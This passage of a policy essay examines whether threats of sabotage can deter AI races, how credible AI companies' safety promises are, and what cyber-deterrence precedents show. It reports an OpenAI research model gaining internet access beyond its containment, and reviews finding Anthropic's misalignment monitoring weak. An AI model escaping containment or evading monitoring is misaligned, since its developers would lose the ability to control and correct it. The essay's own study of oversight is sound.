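Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. Physically damaging equipment with malicious software is also hard. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Data centres contain different kinds of equipment under different operators, who could switch off the power before an attack spread. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, which he admits are a small sample, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects slowed down but carried on. If he is right, a racer whose project is sabotaged can start again, and delay alone will not deter it.

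*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a related objection, that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage. In the calculation above, this sets L close to zero, so the chance of successful sabotage would have to approach 100%. Mazarr later added that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

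Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is fragile because it depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, on laboratories with lax security, and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a racer would rather spend on research. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. Sabotaging projects that use the riskiest methods might push the rival towards safer ones, and a rival that fortified its data centres and refused to talk would have revealed its intentions.

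The first reply gives good reason to think a large attack could cause a long delay, especially if it cut off the supply of chips. Accepting the second means giving up part of the original claim, because a rival that has been slowed down is still racing. Slowing a rival and learning how determined it is may well be worthwhile anyway.

A state that could carry out the sabotage might still be afraid to. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would run that risk if it damaged an American AI project with a cyberattack, and a missile strike would probably be more dangerous still. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague deterrents work. If the threat protects the power grid, it might also protect data centres, in which case it is an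 argument against MAIM. Whether it protects them depends largely on whether Washington would treat a company's data centre as critical infrastructure, and whether Beijing believes that it would.

Rehman and colleagues also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that it might attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race to superintelligence, arguing that rivals would spy on each other and consider sabotage with or without MAIM. They are probably right about the spying. But governments give one another more to fear when they openly prepare to strike first and deliberately keep their own projects exposed.

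Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make themselves harder to hurt in case the promise fails. They would disperse and protect their data centres, keep up in AI development and prepare the rest of society for disruption. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend building resilience without restricting American progress. Both ideas are closer than MAIM to the Cold War practice of protecting forces so that neither side gains by attacking first. They do less to address the risk that a company loses control of its own system.

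Mazarr is confident largely because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields. If it does, no single moment will justify a war. Delaney is less sure. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these estimates, which are one analyst's judgements, gives about a 25% chance that all three happen, even though each step is more likely than not.

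### Whom does the threat address?

Delaney acknowledges that treating the United States as one decision-maker is a simplification, because private companies make many of the important choices about AI. He expects the government to take more control if China starts sabotaging projects. The government might do so, but a threat of sabotage has to deter before it is carried out, while the companies are still making those choices.

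A company and its government would weigh the gains and losses of racing differently. The company could gain future revenue and a lead over its competitors, and its losses would mostly be the costs of equipment and delay, some of which it might pass on to others. The government's gains would include military power, and its losses would include the risk of war. A threat to wreck a data centre might therefore frighten the company's directors but not the president. If the threat were war, the president might be frightened while the company kept training its model, assuming that nobody would fight over it.

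Private ownership also changes what the threatener is demanding. A state that builds its own weapon can comply by doing nothing, but when companies build the model, the project continues unless the government acts against its own firms. The threat is then compellence, with all the difficulties that Schelling described. Abecassis notes the further obstacle that a government may let its companies go ahead because it fears any interference would spoil its chance of winning.

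The government would next have to make every company obey. Anthropic obeyed the export order of June 2026 within hours, but that order covered models it had already released, while an order to stop a training run would apply to laboratory work that customers never see. The order would also have to cover every competitor, because a company that stopped alone would lose the market to the others. Jason Ross Arnold put the number of American laboratories developing frontier models at a dozen or more in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025).

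Having several laboratories to stop also makes the saboteur's task harder. Suppose, again for illustration, that a foreign intelligence service has a 90% chance of spotting a dangerous project at each of five independent laboratories. It has only a 59% chance of spotting all five (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). If sabotage then works nine times out of ten, each laboratory faces an 81% chance of being stopped, just above the 80% threshold in the earlier example, but the chance that all five are stopped is only 35%. Each company might decide to hold back, given its own odds. But a government that would benefit if any one of them succeeded has much less reason to call off the race, because there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

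Real laboratories are less independent than this. Several may rely on the same chip supplier or rent space in the same data centre, so one act of sabotage could hit them all, and one spy at a supplier could learn about them all. These connections help the saboteur, but they also make an attack on one company's project likely to hurt others that have complied.

A deterrent threat needs an assurance that those who comply will not be attacked, which is difficult to give when private companies build the AI. If four companies stop and a fifth continues in secret, the rival state may conclude that the government deceived it, and attack. The government may not have known, or it may have known and found it convenient to blame the company. The rival has little means of telling which, so the companies that stopped would have no firm promise of safety.

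### Unequal targets

The word "mutual" suggests that both sides have similar amounts to lose, but China has less computing power to lose than the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. They expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as its American competitor Nvidia.

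Neither figure compares the two countries as a whole, because the first covers only two sites and the second includes chips that Nvidia sells abroad. They still show that trading acts of sabotage would hurt the two sides in very different ways. A strike on Colossus 2 would destroy far more equipment than a strike on Horinger. But China would find its losses harder to replace, because American export controls limit the chips it can buy and Huawei makes relatively few. The United States could rebuild from a much larger supply, which weakens a Chinese threat to delay American AI development through sabotage.

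The inequality also gives the two governments different incentives to accept the bargain, because the one that is behind has the most to gain from a rule against racing ahead and the leader has the most to give up. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could refuse the bargain, protect its data centres and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. Countries with weaker AI programmes are in a different position. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia would also have few AI projects of its own that other countries could threaten.

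A state could also steal a rival's model instead of sabotaging it, an option nuclear strategists had less reason to consider. A reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that stealing a model's weights counts as maiming because it narrows the gap between rivals. The company would keep its model but lose the exclusive possession that made it commercially valuable, and its government might hardly notice a change in the balance of power until much later.

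### Does commercial openness make progress easier to see?

Companies announce new models, publish test results and sell access to anyone who can pay, including, in many cases, foreign intelligence officers, while an army developing a secret weapon does none of this. On the face of it, private ownership should make a race easier to watch and mistakes less likely.

Arnold doubts that outsiders can see enough of a country's AI progress for deterrence to work. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm or more efficient use of data can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less than American frontier models cost, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too short for an intelligence service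 to follow, and it happens in many laboratories at once. Spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology, so monitoring can itself cause a dispute.

He describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what turned out to be a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and respond too late. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other, because a government that attacks on weaker evidence will miss fewer real projects but hit more harmless ones.

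Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is a danger in any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would at least give states a reason to accept transparency. How well this works depends on what states need to see. Cottier and Bye found a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia, and the villages demolished to make room for it, without a spy agency's help. Huawei's documents indicated that the site had servers suited to training large models. The same servers can run finished models for customers, and the site probably serves many kinds of user. Satellite images can show how much AI a site could support, but MAIM's red line concerns how people use the site.

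In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, evidence that no satellite could have supplied. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the results on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own computer code. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures across the industry were urgent enough to outweigh this.

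In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The published chart also includes an internal model that METR left out of this calculation.

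A rival state would want this sort of information most, and it came about nine months after the pace changed. Customers had seen better models in the meantime, but those could have had other causes, such as improvements made after pretraining. The record also weakens the case for relying on gradual progress. Delaney had thought that a jump would be surprising, given fairly steady trends. A faster fall in loss at one company is far from a decisive military advantage, but it shows that a trend can change sharply before outsiders have the figures to prove it.

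Counting chips would not have revealed the change reliably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers pretraining loss a much better guide than computing power, because much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using that power more efficiently. The staff member was unsure that pretraining loss was exactly the right measure. It does not directly show whether AI systems are doing research on their own, which is where Hendrycks would draw the line, and it leaves out abilities that developers add after pretraining.

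OpenAI's disclosure was unusual. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called it "great and rare transparency", and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. Companies disclose what they want customers, investors and regulators to know. They share a lot about finished products but much less about unreleased models and the methods behind them, which a rival would need to judge. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights are more open in one respect, since anyone can examine the result, but nobody can tell from the weights what the company is training next.

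OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. A foreign government would have to trust the company's figures or steal the means of checking them, at least until states agreed on some form of monitoring. It would also have to consider that a firm seeking investment has a reason to exaggerate its progress, while a firm that expected a rival to sabotage its data centres would have a strong reason to understate its progress or stop publishing.

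## Can the signals and promises of an AI company be believed?

Any company can publish flattering figures or promise to be careful. Before a foreign government relies on such statements, it needs to know what a dishonest or careless company would lose by making them. The political scientist James Fearon's 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* examines the equivalent problem for states and describes two ways they can make their signals credible by accepting losses or the risk of them.

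A government ties its hands when it does something that would make backing down later more damaging. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy said on television that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate. The speech did him little harm that evening, but he would have lost much support among voters and allies if a missile had been fired and he had done nothing. A government sinks costs when it spends money up front, for example by building a nuclear base on an ally's territory. The money is gone whether or not the government ever defends the ally, but spending it suggests that the government cares about the ally. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, since they suffer only if they back down, although this also raises the risk of war.

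The political scientist Kai Quek later added two more types, which Patell and Guest (2026) explain with his examples in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Maintaining the foreign base is an instalment cost, which the government must pay later whatever it does. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because they save lives if war comes, which offsets some of what the government spent.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four types to AI, including AI companies, in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Anthropic had held back its first Claude model until another firm released something similar, and *Decoding Intentions* treats the lost revenue as a costly signal of restraint. It also argues that the rush following ChatGPT's release overshadowed OpenAI's frank account of GPT-4's dangers. Toner was on OpenAI's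 board at the time. The New York Times later reported that Sam Altman had reprimanded her over the paper a few weeks before the board fired him.

Lost revenue is limited evidence that a company cares about safety, because the company may have other reasons to give it up. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, it lost sales, but it also advertised how powerful the model was and gave some of the world's largest software firms access to it. A company with no interest in safety might have done the same. Anthropic's refusal to drop two restrictions for the Pentagon is better evidence, because a company that didn't care about the restrictions could easily have dropped them.

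### What ties a company's hands

AI companies make their most obvious promises in published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. The policies were voluntary until California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

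California law makes a broken promise punishable, but the fine is small, at most $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so the largest fine for one violation would equal about eight minutes of revenue. A company can also avoid the fine by changing its framework before it breaks the promise, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

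Securities law is stricter about what a company says. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in the document that registers shares for sale, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This makes Anthropic's October 2026 filing more believable than its executives' essays, and the two differ in emphasis. Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. He also finds that the company's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Closing the loop is close to the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks wants states to deter.

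However, investors can't sue a company just for changing its mind, and a careful lawyer will list that possibility among the risks. Contracts may even bind a company to the wrong promise. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion on hand. To pay the difference, it has to sell a great deal of AI or raise money from investors who expect it to. Anthropic has tied its hands, in Fearon's sense, but the commitment is to growth. Its customers can leave if the service is bad or the company leaks their data, but few of them would complain that it had failed to pause.

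### Who can bind Anthropic, and who can release it

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in trying to bind itself. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds a single special share that lets it elect a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes the trust as bringing together experts in AI and ethics.

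The seven founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, including the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic cannot dilute this share by issuing more stock. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses if the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

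Impatient investors therefore have little power to make Anthropic break a safety promise, but the founders and trustees are still free to break one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so a trustee who thought a model too dangerous could only advise the company or help replace directors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had found no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

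The trust's power is also limited. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a board committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its dismissal of that director without cause, and send the matter to an employee vote. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the company's charter shortly before the filing and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Any such mechanism would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Unlike an army that has burned its bridge in view of the enemy, Anthropic's founders may be able to reverse their commitment with the help of their staff, under terms that outsiders cannot fully read.

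The precedents are few and discouraging. According to Fortune (2026), the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter found only three profit-making companies that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One failed, and the other two are OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, but employees and investors forced his return four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so the episode didn't test a safety promise, though it showed that a board with full legal power may be unable to use it.

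OpenAI has since accepted a firmer constraint. Under an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025, a safety committee of its controlling non-profit can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker reports. Altman or someone he designates still makes the ordinary release decision. Because a state official is party to the agreement, OpenAI would find it harder to rewrite than a policy on its website. Outsiders cannot easily judge how willing the committee is to use its power, and many of the non-profit's directors also sit on the board of the business.

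### How the conditions for pausing changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became dangerous faster than it could secure them, it would pause training until the protections caught up. The second version, in October 2024, kept this promise but added in a footnote that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same danger point without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied a stricter security standard to a new model, Anthropic narrowed what that standard had to guard against.

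The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop even if competitors did not. Time reported that Anthropic would now consider a delay only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". By August the company had also changed two danger thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

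OpenAI made a similar change. The first draft of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, said the company would not release a model that still rated "high" for risk after safeguards, and would not continue developing one that rated "critical". The second version, from April 2025, replaced these fixed limits with a judgement. OpenAI may release a model with "high" capabilities once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a "critical" one needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection.

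Anthropic and OpenAI both made their promises depend on what competitors do. This is reasonable for a firm that expects to be overtaken, but it removes most of the promises' value to a rival state. Neither company faced a penalty for breaking its promise, because each changed the wording first. States also reserve the right to withdraw from their commitments. A member of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons can withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. The two companies could revise their policies without notifying anyone in advance.

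OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its own account, "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026). In August it had announced a narrower pause, covering some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

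The dates, the cause and the 35 seconds all come from OpenAI. Neither customers nor satellites could have confirmed the pause, and even a fall in electricity use could have had another cause. A foreign government that slowed its own laboratories in response would have been relying on the company's word. OpenAI's account is still somewhat credible, because admitting that a model escaped its containment is embarrassing, and a company with nothing to report would have little reason to invent the story. The pause also suggests that OpenAI can stop quickly when it wants to, but it is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for longer with a competitor close behind.

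### What reviewers found at Anthropic

The fullest outside checks of 2026 concerned Anthropic's claims about misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating one step, to "low". A company has nothing obvious to gain by announcing that its products have become riskier, so the change is more credible than an improvement would have been.

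In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August claim on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mostly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

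If a model is safe mainly because it is not yet very capable, that assurance expires as the company's models improve, and extending it requires better evidence. The review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic did neither, and allowed criticism that a company concerned only with appearances would have suppressed. But readers see only the reviews that are published, so they can't know how many critical ones would get past a veto.

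According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and had no veto over their analysis of the risks. Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. A promise that depends on a threshold is harder to believe if the company decides when its models have reached it.

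The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

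Before the October and November findings, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be one. Its staff have social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them, the organisation is small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. The findings rebut part of this argument, since METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on important points. They don't resolve the problem of revocable access, because Anthropic can still remove METR after an unwelcome report, as a bank cannot do with its supervisor.

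### A government's promise on behalf of its firms

Most arms control agreements would be between states, so a rival also has to decide whether to believe Washington's promises about what American companies will do. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains both with a foreign government and with legislators, officials and interest groups at home, whose consent it needs. Putnam calls the agreements that would win this consent the government's win-set, and a deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

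Nuclear arms control also required bargaining at home. In 1963 Kennedy agreed with Britain and the Soviet Union to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. To satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Senate, he promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued support for the weapons laboratories. The government funded those laboratories, so it could buy their acceptance through the budget. AI companies have their own money and customers, and they can challenge the government in court. In August and September 2026 two courts disagreed about what the Pentagon could do to Anthropic, so the government could not have confidently told a foreign partner how much power it had over that one firm.

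Putnam also separates voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it wants to, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot deliver what it promised. Private ownership makes involuntary defection more likely and makes it easier for a government to pass off voluntary defection as involuntary. Before an agreement is reached, a negotiator with a small win-set can get better terms by saying that the people at home will accept nothing more, so every government has a reason to exaggerate its companies' resistance. Public opposition from the companies would make that claim more convincing, whether or not the government had encouraged it.

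Even if every company obeys, a deeper difficulty remains. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that two states can fight even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. If one is rising fast, the other would accept a fair division now and in the future. But the rising state cannot bind itself to keep offering one once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

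Patell and Guest apply this to an American lead in AI. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, and they build a game in which the leader may be restrained or aggressive and the rival cannot tell which. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. An aggressive leader that would lose 60 by breaking its promise still comes out 40 ahead, so the penalty has to reach 100 before the promise holds. Sunk costs do not make the promise more credible. If the leader spends 10 on looking peaceful, it loses the 10 whether or not it keeps its promise, so it has as much to gain from breaking it as before. An aggressive leader would also spend the 10 to avoid being attacked early, so the spending does not help the rival tell which type of leader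 it faces.

The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. Foreign disapproval also means little to a state that no longer needs other countries' cooperation. The type shift problem is that intentions change, because governments change and power may alter the people who hold it.

War is easier to avoid in this game if the rival needs only partial reassurance. Suppose the rival loses 20 by attacking early and 100 by being dominated. It should then attack only if it puts the chance of domination above 20%. Measures that lowered its estimate from 25% to 15% would prevent the war, even without proof of American intentions. Patell and Guest consider restraint worth trying because they think real rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one and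 whether it would use it.

The proposed near-term package combines several weak measures. American diplomats would keep talking to rivals, officially and unofficially. Developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The president would appoint people with a record of restraint, and Congress would gain more say over first strikes and covert action, and more information about secret weapons programmes derived from AI. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that would seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that automatically disable American assets after an American first strike.

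Patell and Guest acknowledge that the obstacles are severe. Nobody can yet make a model reliably refuse a type of request. A rival would have to verify that the known models were harmless and that no secret ones existed. A model that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that someone else turned into weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse. Locking in a model's behaviour permanently would also make its mistakes harder to correct.

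One answer to the objection that companies, not the government, build the models is that the government can buy from them or draw closer to them. Chinese military researchers already treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. If Beijing thinks this way, it may hold Washington responsible for a company's boasts as well as its models. But companies own the model specifications and most of the chips, two of the things Washington would need to bind itself. In 2026 a company insisted on restrictions and the Pentagon wanted them removed. A Chinese official who followed the dispute would have good reason to doubt a later American promise to build restraint into military AI.

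### Are companies easier to read than governments?

An AI company is less able to keep secrets than a state with a secret weapons programme, which can keep its staff silent and its records classified. The company works among competitors, investors, journalists and employees who may leave for another firm, and a lawsuit can put its letters on the public record. Amazon's tip about Fable and the Pentagon negotiator's letter to Amodei both became public within months. Rival AI companies have also taken part in a shared risk assessment, which nuclear rivals in the 1950s never did. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers.

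This openness helps outsiders judge what a company has done and is doing much more than what it will do next year, which the company itself may not know. Outsiders can compare successive versions of a safety policy, and every rival has an incentive to disprove a company's claim that its released model is safe. Competition helps expose false claims, but it also pressures companies to weaken their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave themselves more freedom to continue if others did, and members of the public who noticed the changes had few ways to penalize them. Agreements among the firms might remove some of that pressure.

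A foreign rival may know far less about what happens inside a ministry than inside Anthropic, but a ratified treaty has legal force, outlasts the people who signed it and takes more than a board decision to undo. So a rival probably learns more about current work from a company's disclosures but has more reason to expect a limit to last when a government commits to it. It needs both the disclosures and the commitment, and the disclosures leave out some of what it would most want to know. Anthropic said its November redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, and a rival state is likely to have some of those developers within its borders.

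## What does cyber deterrence show about strategic assets in private hands?

Governments have spent decades trying to deter attacks on computer networks they do not own. Companies run many of the pipelines, power grids, banks and hospitals that a foreign state might want to disrupt, and a government often learns of an attack from the company that suffered it. Cyber conflict is therefore the closest precedent for a contest over privately owned AI.

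American officials often say that the private sector owns 85% of the country's critical infrastructure. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, traced the figure to a 2002 national strategy that gave no source. He also describes a student study of the water, energy and food sectors, which found that the private share depends on what you count. In Florida, for example, private owners hold 77% of utilities, but the publicly owned 23% serve 92% of the population. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) says only that "much" of this infrastructure is privately owned, and the evidence does not support a more precise claim.

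### Four ways to discourage an attack

In his 2016 paper *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that nuclear deterrence had given people the wrong standard for cyberspace. The United States aims to prevent every nuclear attack, but it treats most hostile acts online more like crime, which it tries to reduce but doesn't expect to end. Nye described four routes to dissuasion.

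A government can punish a cyberattack offline, with sanctions, criminal charges or military force. But it has to know whom to punish, and attackers can route attacks through servers in several countries or hire criminals to carry them out. Nye thought attribution was a matter of degree. A government can rely on spies as well as technical traces, and an attacker who denies responsibility cannot be sure of being believed. But a government that wants public support for retaliation may have to reveal how it knows who was responsible, and can lose the source by doing so.

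Deterrence by denial works even if nobody identifies the attacker. Good defences waste an attacker's time and money, and an attacker gains little from a victim that recovers quickly. But companies pay for most of these defences and have reason to spend too little on them. Suppose a company faces a 5% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $40 million and everyone else $400 million, and that extra security costing $3 million a year would remove the danger. The security would save the country as a whole $22 million a year on average, but only $2 million of that would go to the company, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

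**Entanglement** means that an attack would also harm the attacker. In 2009 China's army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan, and the central bank pointed out how much China would lose. A Chinese attack on the American power grid would similarly hurt China. North Korea trades so little that entanglement hardly restrains it.

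**Norms** can deter an attack because it would damage the attacker's reputation. The same program can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it, so Nye doubted that states could ban cyber weapons as a class. He thought a taboo on attacking certain targets was more realistic. The United States had proposed a peacetime taboo on intentionally damaging infrastructure that serves the public.

Nye's best evidence that threats can protect companies came from commercial espionage. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets, and the following summer it signalled that sanctions might follow. In September 2015 President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support such theft for economic advantage. But Nye reports that some of the victim companies feared reprisals and thought it cheaper to accept the loss of their secrets. A government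 that extends deterrence to a firm may therefore be acting against the firm's wishes.

In 2018 US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted a doctrine of persistent engagement, which means operating continuously against attackers instead of threatening retaliation. Its theorists, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, argued that rivals in constant contact online will keep testing each other regardless of threats, so it is better to keep disrupting them. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* treats the doctrine as an addition to deterrence, because an attacker who keeps losing tools and servers also faces higher costs. The doctrine requires less of the victim's government than a credible threat of war does, and it suits frequent attacks that are each small.

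### Sony Pictures and the threshold for retaliation

In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its employees' emails. They wanted Sony to withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about an assassination attempt on North Korea's leader, and threatened violence against cinemas. Fortune (2014) reported that Sony cancelled the planned opening after the largest American cinema chains refused to show the film. Sony later released it online and in some independent cinemas. The company reported about $15 million in investigation and repair costs for that quarter.

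On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea for the hack. President Obama called it "an act of cyber vandalism that was very costly", according to The Herald, and said he did not think it was an act of war. He promised a proportionate response. On 2 January 2015 he signed an order for new sanctions, which officials described as the first the United States had imposed over a cyberattack on an American company (Dwyer, 2015, *President Obama Sanctions North Korea After Sony Cyberattack*). They covered ten individuals and three North Korean organisations, including the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency. All three organisations were already under American sanctions.

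Obama thus treated the attack on a firm as the state's business, but not as an attack on the state. That left him free to respond without going to war, but it also showed other governments roughly how much they could do to an American company while facing only some sanctions. Haggard and Lindsay (2015), in *North Korea and the Sony Hack*, saw this as an example of the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that are both unlikely to start a general war have more room for smaller provocations. They thought policymakers could make limited attacks less attractive by adjusting how ambiguous the threshold was, but could never deter every kind of harassment.

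The sanctions did not end North Korean hacking. In December 2017 the United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry, malicious software that had disrupted hospitals and businesses around the world that May.

### Who paid for NotPetya

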